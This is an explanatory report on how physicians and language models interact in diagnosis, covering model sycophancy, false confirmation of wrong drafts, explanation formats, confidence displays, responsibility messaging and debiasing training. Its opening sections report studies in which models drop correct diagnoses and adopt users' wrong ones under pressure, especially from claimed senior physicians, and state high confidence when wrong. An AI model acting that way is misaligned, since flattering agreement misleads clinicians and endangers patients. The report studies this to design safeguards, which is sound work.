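Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It may come partly from how developers train models. They show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second program, called a preference model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly with the preference model. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

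A model can reasonably shift somewhat towards a physician's draft, because the physician has seen the patient and may have noticed something that is missing from the notes. A human consultant would take that into account too. But a physician who then treats the model's agreement as independent evidence counts their own opinion twice.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and listed five diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning new symptoms. By the end, the models had made the patient's diagnosis their leading one in 23 percent of conversations. The rate was 32 percent when the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, as a physician's mistake usually would be.

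Newer commercial models did better. When the patient proposed a close alternative diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11 percent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16 percent. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 3 percent of the time, and the older Gemma-3-27B accepted it 50 percent of the time.

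But a model can stop giving the correct answer without adopting the user's. In exam-style cases with a close alternative, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct fell by about 12 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 11 to 32 points across all nine models. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may differ with them on.

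*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports an experiment on six older models in which a patient's wrong self-diagnosis lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Between 47 and 81 percent of the models' errors matched the patient's self-diagnosis, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

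These tests are an imperfect guide to how a model responds to a physician's draft. In a draft, the physician gives an opinion once, before the model has answered, and doesn't argue. But a model may defer more to a physician than to a patient. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asked models to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a right answer in 46 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59 percent. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians were the most effective at changing the models' answers.

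The two sources give conflicting evidence on whether medical training helps a model stay independent. In EchoBench, models built for medicine did worst, with failure rates above 95 percent for some, although part of this was because they didn't follow instructions at all. In the test with simulated patients, MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48 percent of conversations about a close alternative, compared with 79 percent for Gemma-3-27B, a general model with the same base. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will be more independent than a general one.

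### When the model agrees with a mistake

A physician whose mistake the model repeats may think the diagnosis has been checked, while a physician who gets no second opinion knows it hasn't. The invented strong-model example shows how much less agreement could mean if the model copies the physician's draft. In that example, the physician is right about 75 of 100 patients and the model is right about 90. Suppose they independently make the same mistake about two patients, and the model copies some share of the drafts it would otherwise have disagreed with.

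| Patients out of 100 (invented) | Model copies none | Model copies a quarter | Model copies all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and model agree | 72 | 79 | 100 |
| They agree on a wrong diagnosis | 2 | 7.75 | 25 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Right final diagnoses | 83 | 81 | 75 |

If the model copies a quarter of those drafts, only two more patients get a wrong final diagnosis, but the risk that a diagnosis is wrong when the physician and model agree more than triples. The physician can't detect the copying, because a copied diagnosis looks the same as independent agreement. If the model copies every draft, consulting it is useless. Copying does keep the physician from giving up some correct diagnoses, but with a strong model, the physician would give up few of them anyway.

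*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* measured this kind of false confirmation in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without a program's help. The researchers looked only at cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. They counted the program's mistake as similar if its estimate was within 15 points of the expert's and wrong in the same direction.

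When the program had made a similar mistake, its estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final answer, compared with 0.25 for the expert's own first estimate. When its estimate was further away, its weight was 0.43 and the weight of the expert's first estimate was 0.47. Experts were also more confident after a similar mistake (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24).

The confidence result fits the idea that agreement reassures people who are wrong, but it could also arise because some images looked easy to both the expert and the program, and experts would be more confident about those anyway. The weights are hard to interpret because when two estimates are close, it is difficult to tell which one the final answer followed. Since the researchers left out cases in which the expert ended up right, the study can't show how many mistakes the experts would have corrected if the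 program had not agreed with them.

The same paper describes an earlier study by Rosenbacke, in which physicians used an AI to help judge the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors. Many of these errors would probably have remained without the AI, because the dermatology trial suggested that people seldom revise an answer without a reason. False confirmation would add harm only when a physician would otherwise have had doubts and ordered another test or called a colleague, and neither study measured how often that happened.

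People without medical training also gain confidence from agreement. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people diagnosed short cases and then heard a scripted AI recommendation. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed and fell by 0.09 when it disagreed. The researchers did not score answers for correctness, so the result shows only that agreement is reassuring.

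### Keeping the two answers apart

The simplest remedy is to send the model only the case. A physician using an ordinary chatbot can write the differential elsewhere, paste in the case notes, and read the reply before mentioning their own view. This takes no longer than pasting everything at once.

Keeping the draft out of the chat doesn't make the model fully independent, because physicians also decide what goes into the notes. A physician convinced that the patient is having a heart attack might mention the ECG and the troponin but leave out the suitcase and the low blood pressure in the left arm. Sending the original measurements and the nurse's notes as well would be safer. But these records may contain someone's working diagnosis, such as "suspected ACS", which could influence the model as a draft would.

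Software can go further and lock both answers before anyone compares them. It would store the physician's draft, request the model's list from the case alone, and then display the two together. A separate request could then produce a table of comments on each diagnosis, like the one Everett's system offered. The physician would still get a critique of the draft, but the model's original list would already be on record.

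That record would be useful if the physician then argued with the model. In one version of the test with simulated patients, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming another diagnosis or offering new evidence, and the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65 percent of these conversations. So a physician who questions a correct suggestion of dissection and sees the model withdraw it has learned very little.

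A hospital could test whether its own model stays independent by using the design in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. The study gave models the same case in a neutral form, with a wrong diagnosis added, and with that diagnosis attributed to an authority. It looked for cases in which a model was right in the neutral version but adopted the wrong diagnosis in another. The hospital's wrong diagnoses should be mistakes from physicians' real drafts.

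### Combining the lists by rule

Another remedy is to combine independent lists by formula. Zöller and colleagues did this with differentials from five models and from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform.

Each diagnosis received one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points according to how accurate the physicians or the model had been on other cases, then added them up.

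Suppose the physician seeing the man with chest pain lists dissection, acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism, in that order, while the model lists acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism and dissection. With equal weights, acute coronary syndrome gets 1.5 points and dissection gets 1.33, so the formula ranks the wrong diagnosis first. If a second physician independently lists dissection first and acute coronary syndrome second, dissection wins by 2.33 to 2. But if the physician's draft had put acute coronary syndrome first and the model had read and copied it, the model's list would have added points to the physician's mistake.

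Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone. Adding a physician improved all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and individual physicians listed it in 30 to 38 percent of the cases each model missed. Physicians missed it in 49 percent of cases, and the models listed it in 31 to 51 percent of those.

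The models also agreed with each other more often than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. A second model is therefore a less independent check on the first than a physician is.

The gains would probably be smaller in practice. Zöller and colleagues note that the platform's editors may have left out many of the straightforward cases that physicians usually see, and they treat the improvement as an upper limit. The best model gained least from adding a physician, so current models might gain even less.

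A hospital could also bring in a second person when the physician and the model disagree, as in the simulation by Berger and colleagues. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, tested a version in which the first reader never saw the AI's answer and the majority decided. This procedure was more accurate than alternatives such as answering first and then seeing the AI's answer for MRI scans (87 percent), X-rays (89 percent) and endoscopy (85 percent). For ECGs, showing the AI's answer from the start was most accurate, at 82 percent.

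The AI systems in these studies were not chatbots responding to a physician's draft, so the results can't show how much harm a language model does by echoing that draft. Some of the procedure's advantage may come from the extra person rather than from hiding the AI's answer.

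## Effects of explanations, stated uncertainty and framing

A model's diagnosis can be presented in many ways. For the man with chest pain, the screen might show only "acute coronary syndrome", or it might show five ranked diagnoses, step-by-step reasoning from the ECG and the troponin, a passage from a guideline, or a confidence of 70 percent. The hospital might also remind the physician of who is responsible for a mistake. If one of these choices helped physicians reject wrong suggestions while still accepting right ones, it might do more good than having them write their own differential first, and they could skip that step.

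Research on how explanations affect clinicians began before language models. Designers of image-reading programs often add a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. A 2023 *JAMA* trial led by Sarah Jabbour tested these maps on chest X-rays. An ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians apparently did not use the maps to detect the bias, which a map could have revealed by highlighting an irrelevant part of the X-ray.

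### Step-by-step reasoning or a ranked list

Written reasons are easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting GPT-4's answers. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each (2,020 assessments). Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis.

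A control group of radiologists worked without GPT-4. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| Format | GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Radiologists' answer matched a wrong leading diagnosis |
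|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. This result matters to the dispute over whether physicians should write their differential first, because the ranked list resembles what physicians saw in Everett's trial. If that format encourages people to accept the first diagnosis listed, trials that use it may overstate the danger of other formats.

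Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes physicians feel it covers every possibility. But in three of the seven cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Mistakes in those three cases could come from anchoring on the first diagnosis, but not from a false sense that the list was complete.

The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The table gives little support for this, except in the comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with almost no reasoning matched wrong answers about as often as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also did not subtract the matches that would have occurred anyway, although some radiologists in the control group probably made the same mistakes without seeing GPT-4's answer.

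Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and its leading diagnosis was right 15 percentage points more often than in the ranked lists. If seeing a right suggestion instead of a wrong one raises a radiologist's chance of being right by 50 points, the better diagnoses alone would add 7.5 points, most of the 9.7-point gap between the two groups.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference by looking only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Radiologists were right 94 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96 percent with the ranked list, 90 percent with the diagnosis only and 78 percent without GPT-4.

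That check is less damaging than it looks, because the published percentages fit a subset of just eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. The subset therefore shows that the format hardly matters when the model is right, but can't show whether the same is true when it is wrong.

In a separate analysis of all the cases, the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and step-by-step reasoning still did better. But GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, four with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the ranked list, and some wrong diagnoses are more plausible than others. A better test would attach different explanations to the same diagnosis.

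### Different effects on physicians and the public

In the dermatology study that also compared the two orders, Xu and colleagues showed participants the image classifier's diagnosis with its confidence alone, with a heat map, with similar images, or with reasons written by GPT-4V.

Among members of the public judging moles, written reasons increased both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. With reasons, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the program was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the prediction and confidence, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6.

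Written reasons therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the program was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the program was wrong. They would improve average accuracy as long as the program was wrong less than about 42 percent of the time (4.8 / 11.3). It was wrong on about one image in six, so the public did better overall with the reasons.

GPT-4V's explanations for wrong predictions rarely described features absent from the image. In one case, the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's text described the mole as asymmetrical. This description was fair, but asymmetry is also a recognised warning sign of melanoma.

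By contrast, the primary care physicians, who had a harder task, improved their first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw GPT-4V's reasons. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance. The true effect of adding reasons could plausibly range from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

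Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and point out that 320 medical students who did the same task were more likely to defer. But the physicians got few answers right to begin with, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much. The study is therefore better evidence that written reasons can mislead the public than that they don't mislead physicians.

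Written reasons seemed to make physicians better at judging whether their own answers were correct. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with GPT-4V's reasons and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful in a clinic, where an uncertain physician can order another test or ask a colleague.

Specialists may gain a little from explanations that resemble their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with an image program's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations added, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people an explanation after an AI's answer increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

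### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The dermatology trial described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* shows how citations can fail to give physicians something independent to check. The model's answers came with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and physicians had to judge whether each passage supported the model's answer before they could revise their own answers.

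In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists also answered first, but then saw only the AI's label, with no reasons or sources.

| What physicians saw after answering | Uptake of right suggestions | Uptake of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A label alone | 10% | 14% |
| An answer with citations, all decisions | 64% | 35% |
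| At least one citation judged supportive | 77% | 65% |
| No citation judged supportive | 34% | 8% |

Physicians who wrote their own diagnosis first varied widely in how much they resisted the AI's advice. The dermatologists who saw a label ignored nearly all advice, good or bad, while those who saw an answer with citations accepted most of the good advice and about a third of the bad. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the citations alone can't account for the difference. But the gaps between these rows are larger than any difference researchers have found between writing first and seeing the AI's advice first.

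The citations gave physicians some information about whether the model was right. Physicians judged that at least one citation supported the model's answer in 71 percent of cases when only the model was right, compared with 48 percent when only the physician was right. But when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

A passage can be accurate and relevant without settling the diagnosis. For example, a guideline linking ECG changes and a raised troponin to acute coronary syndrome does not rule out dissection.

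The trial does not prove that the citations caused these switches. Physicians rated the cited passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages higher. The figures for wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions. The researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that merely share its topic, and no passages at all. They also cite an experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a model's answers even when chosen at random.

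### What a confidence figure has to do

If reasons and citations can make a wrong answer more convincing, a warning that the answer is uncertain might help. For such a warning to be useful, the model's stated confidence should match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten suggestions given with 90 percent confidence are correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes this match, called calibration, as the usual standard.

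Even well-calibrated confidence may not help a physician identify a model's errors. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and states 80 percent confidence for every patient. It is perfectly calibrated, but the physician can't tell from its stated confidence which 20 diagnoses are wrong.

Now suppose the model states 90 percent confidence for 80 of the patients and diagnoses 72 of them correctly, and states 40 percent for the other 20 and diagnoses eight correctly. It is still calibrated, but 12 of its 20 errors are among the 20 low-confidence cases. A physician who is right 60 percent of the time could follow the model for the first 80 patients and their own judgement for the other 20. They would diagnose 72 + 12 = 84 patients correctly, compared with 60 alone and 80 by always following the model.

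The gain depends on the physician being better than the model when the model is unsure. If those 20 patients are hard for everyone and the physician is right about only eight of them, the total falls back to 80. The gain also depends on the physician trusting the model when its stated confidence is high and thinking independently when it is low.

Models can express high confidence even when they are wrong. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working without radiologists' input rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 for every wrong prediction. The general practice trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues described replies from language models that sounded very certain and whose limits became apparent only when the user challenged them.

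Clinicians do not always act on uncertainty scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would have reassured the experts. The study had no comparison group that saw no scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

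*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that participants diagnosing breast cancer agreed less with the AI and took longer when it showed low confidence, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Performance was very slightly lower when the AI showed high confidence.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result with a language model, a 7.6-point increase in scores from warning cues. Physicians who received the cues saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The display used the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

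This avoids the problem of a model being confident in its own mistakes, but it may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so other models had a good chance of recognising them. Zöller and colleagues found that when a model makes its own mistake, others often make the same one. Three models that all favour acute coronary syndrome for the man with chest pain would give the wrong diagnosis a green light. The trial also combined two cues, so it can't show whether the case-by-case rating helped more than the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

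A hospital could also hide suggestions when the model's confidence is low. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that clinicians must spend time checking every suggestion and that confident mistakes may bias them. In the invented example, hiding the 20 uncertain suggestions would remove 12 wrong diagnoses and eight right ones. The other eight wrong diagnoses would still appear, each with a stated confidence of 90 percent.

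A single confidence figure also suits a single diagnosis better than a differential. If a reply lists five conditions, "70 percent" could refer to the chance that the leading diagnosis is right or the chance that the right one is somewhere on the list. These can differ substantially. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis first in 65 percent of cases and included it somewhere on the list in 80 percent.

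### Who gave the advice and who answers for it

Physicians may also weigh the same advice differently depending on who or what they think wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated medical advice as somewhat more reliable when its label named a human author than when it named an AI. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no more reliable than advice labelled as the work of an AI alone.

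The content of advice probably matters more than its label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but this difference was modest compared with the effect of how intuitive the advice seemed. If physicians react similarly, they will be most sceptical of a suggestion that contradicts their first impression, such as dissection when they expect a heart attack, which is also when a correct suggestion is most valuable. Both studies measured opinions of advice instead of physicians' diagnoses, so they do not provide the comparison between a model and a human consultant needed to address Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's criticism.

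A hospital has more control over how it assigns responsibility. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested several ways of assigning it with 96 physicians, 24 in each group. For each of ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, the physicians gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence and then read a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses agreed, the software went on to the next case. If they differed, the physicians could revise their answer.

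One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group saw reminders about accountability when the physician and GPT-5.2 disagreed, an arrangement Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group received no such messages.

| Responsibility message | Right final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
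|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Reminding physicians when there was a disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group, with a plausible range of 4.3 to 20.7. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Telling them that responsibility was shared equally may have lowered accuracy, though that result could be due to chance, and it left them much more confident than they should have been. Liu and Wu suspect that physicians who share responsibility check less carefully, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

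The groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after physicians saw GPT-5.2's advice. These differences are hard to explain, because physicians in the shared-responsibility and reminder groups both revised their answers more often than the others, yet one group had the lowest final accuracy and the other had the highest. If GPT-5.2 was right about most of these examination cases, as one would expect, more revision should have helped both groups. The published results do not include GPT-5.2's accuracy or separate useful revisions from harmful ones, so *a* and *b* cannot be calculated from them.

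The wording of the messages may matter as much as their timing. Physicians in the full and equal groups also saw reminders at a late stage, while deciding on a final diagnosis, but the content was different because it was about their own arrangement.

Liu and Wu define the confidence gap as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correctness of the answer, scored as 0 or 1. A physician who was 70 percent confident and right on a case would have a gap of 0.3. The reported average of 0.04 would require almost complete confidence in right answers and almost none in wrong ones, which is implausible for physicians who were wrong 28 percent of the time. The figure probably compares average confidence with average accuracy. If so, a physician who was 70 percent confident about every answer and right 70 percent of the time would have a gap of zero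 without knowing which answers were wrong.

The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, but did not enter the trial in a clinical trial registry until later. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the effect was large for such a short message, so the result needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

### A supplement to the written draft

None of this evidence shows that better presentation can replace writing a differential first. The reminders in Liu and Wu's trial depended on a first answer, because software can't detect a disagreement until the physician has committed to a diagnosis. Those reminders could make a written differential more useful by prompting a second look when the physician and the software disagree. But they would not help when both had made the same mistake, because the software then continued without a reminder.

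The traffic light is the best candidate to replace the written draft, because physicians in that trial did not have to write anything before opening ChatGPT's recommendation. It might suit a busy clinic where physicians would not keep writing drafts. Before relying on it, a hospital would need to know how often the light turns green for mistakes that the models make on their own.

No format can make up for a finding that nobody entered, such as the blood pressure in both arms. Besides giving reasons for the diagnosis, a better explanation would at least name the findings that could overturn it, so that the physician could check for them.

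Whether physicians make their own diagnosis before or after seeing the model's may matter more when the model gives persuasive explanations. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians' deference increased most when they saw GPT-4V's reasons before making their own diagnosis, although that result depends on three or four people. The radiology experiment did not vary the order, so it is unknown whether writing a draft first would have made radiologists less likely to be swayed by the top entry in a ranked list.

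Physicians who draft their own differential first may still misjudge the model's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in people's first answer cut their odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42 percent, which helps only when the first answer is right.

Software could also combine the two safeguards by running the model in the background, hiding its answer, and prompting physicians for a written differential only when the model's confidence is low. In the invented example, physicians would write 20 drafts instead of 100 and still have an independent opinion on 12 of the model's 20 errors. They would have no draft for the other eight, which the model made with 90 percent confidence, and a confidence display can't help them catch those errors.

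## Whether physicians can be taught to resist wrong suggestions

When a model's wrong answer sounds confident, the physician has to recognise the mistake from the case itself. Medical educators were trying to teach a similar skill long before language models existed. Writing a differential first is one of several methods, called debiasing, that educators use to stop physicians from settling for the first plausible answer. Most of the research concerns wrong ideas that physicians had on their own or picked up from an earlier case. A model's wrong suggestion causes much the same problem, because the physician already has a plausible diagnosis in mind and can easily overlook the findings against it.

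### Courses, questions and checklists

The simplest method is to teach physicians about cognitive bias. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes a lecture for first-year emergency medicine residents. The lecture covers how fast, intuitive thinking differs from slow, analytical thinking, which biases are common, when to expect them and how to counter them.

A forcing strategy is a rule that physicians apply to themselves during a case. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives general examples, such as asking what the second most likely diagnosis is and which diagnosis the physician must not miss. A more specific rule might require an ECG, a troponin test and a chest X-ray for every adult with chest pain whose condition is getting worse. For the man with chest pain, asking what not to miss could bring dissection to mind, but the fixed set of tests would not include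 measuring blood pressure in both arms. Unlike forcing functions built into software, these rules depend on a busy physician remembering to use them.

In one experiment, a checklist of questions about the physician's own thinking, such as "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?", had no significant benefit, while a checklist of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy.

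Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested these strategies on 191 Canadian medical students. A 90-minute seminar taught 145 of them about two mistakes. One is to stop looking after finding a single problem, such as a broken bone on a hand X-ray that also shows a dislocated finger joint. The other is to choose a common disease over a rarer one that fits better, such as a heart attack instead of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The remaining 46 students had the same time for private study.

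In an examination more than three weeks later, 52 percent of the trained students and 48 percent of the others looked for a second diagnosis when there was one to find. In each group, 45 percent recognised the rarer diseases. The researchers did not randomise the students, and the comparison group was so small that they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. They might have missed a smaller benefit.

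In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomised qualified doctors, all volunteers from the UK, Ireland and North America, to diagnose misleading cases with or without the tool, a mnemonic spelling "SLOW". According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, it made no difference to accuracy.

Some results are more encouraging. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes a non-randomised experiment in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases did better on cases designed to trigger them. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled 41 randomised trials with students of all subjects and found that training reduced biased answers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But every trial had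 an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the researchers could not tell whether the benefit extends to decisions outside the classroom.

### Deliberate reflection on the man with chest pain

Deliberate reflection requires more of the physician than a general warning to think again. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* explains, the physician reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis. They list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and any they would expect but do not see. They then do the same for each alternative and rank all the diagnoses again.

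Suppose the physician seeing the man with chest pain first writes "acute coronary syndrome", and the notes include the blood pressure in both arms. Suppose also that the man has no pain in his arm or jaw, no swollen calf and no trouble breathing, and does not describe his chest pain as tearing.

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | Age, high blood pressure, ECG changes, raised troponin | Sudden pain running through to the back, lower pressure in the left arm | Pain in the arm or jaw |
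| Aortic dissection | High blood pressure, sudden pain running through to the back, lower pressure in the left arm | None that rules it out | Tearing pain |
| Pulmonary embolism | Sudden pain, raised troponin | Lower pressure in the left arm | Swollen calf, breathlessness |

A dissection can account for the ECG and the troponin, but a heart attack does not easily account for the difference between the arms, so the physician moves dissection to the top. If a model's output then lists acute coronary syndrome first, with the man's age, blood pressure and ECG as reasons, the physician can see that all three are already in the table and that none explains the difference between the arms.

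A list of three diagnoses alone would have exposed the conflict less clearly. Physicians in both groups of Everett's trial also had to give findings for and against each diagnosis, because the scoring rubric included them. This may have made the two orders more alike than they would be in a clinic, where a physician who reads the model's answer first might never set out the evidence.

### Small gains from reflection

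In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede's team tested reflection with 36 residents in Rotterdam. They tried to induce availability bias, which is overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. The residents judged the diagnoses in six cases, then diagnosed eight new cases by first impression. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses.

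Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. When they reconsidered the look-alike cases using deliberate reflection, their score rose to 2.03, closing three quarters of the gap. First-year residents showed no such bias and scored higher on the look-alike cases than on the others (2.03 compared with 1.42), but reflection still raised their score to 2.31.

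No participants reviewed the cases a second time without reflecting, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases twice. The bias is also hard to produce reliably. A later experiment with 117 residents used Mamede's method and found no significant effect.

A wrong diagnosis from a colleague is closer to a wrong suggestion from a model. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic teaching, describes a study in which 79 residents read cases with a referral diagnosis. When that diagnosis was misleading, residents confirmed it in 25.9 percent of cases without reflection and 17.6 percent with it. When the referral pointed to the correct diagnosis, accuracy was 49 percent without reflection and 62 percent with it. If these results hold for suggestions from models, reflection would do better than the forcing designs in the meal experiment, which seemed to make people less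 likely to accept good advice as well as bad. But some residents would have chosen the misleading diagnosis without any referral, so the figures do not show how many correct diagnoses reflection preserved.

Across many experiments, reasoning tools have improved diagnostic accuracy only slightly on average. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis by Staal and colleagues, included 29 studies of tools that physicians or students used while making a diagnosis. Without the three studies in which people practiced with the tool, the average gain was 0.20 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.29. An average person using such a tool would score higher than about 58 percent of people without one. The researchers found no factor that made the gain larger.

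An earlier review, which Monash Health (2020) summarises, found that reflection was the only method that worked among those tested in 44 studies. It rated the results of only five of those studies as "clear and likely to be true".

Reflection does not help everyone. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 students diagnosed cases by first impression, with a short reflection exercise, or with a long one. Neither exercise improved accuracy. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students diagnosed skin lesions more accurately after reflecting, but became no better at judging when they were right. That judgment matters when a model disagrees with a physician, who must then decide which answer to doubt.

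Another objection is that reflection takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial on the Rotterdam experiment by Stephen Pauker and John Wong, who argued that reflection is practical only if physicians use it selectively, and that nobody had explained how they would know when to use it. Physicians are not good at guessing when they need it. When residents in another experiment could choose which cases to reconsider, they changed their diagnosis in only 8 percent of those they had got wrong. A difference between the physician's written draft and the model's answer shows when to reflect, and the physician could save full reflection for those patients.

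### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why physicians make these mistakes, and each explanation has different implications for writing a differential first. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking and calls these errors highly preventable. Ginsburg's course starts from the same view. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to Norman, adds that physicians reason quickly and seldom record the steps, so flaws are hard to detect. A written differential would at least leave a record to examine.

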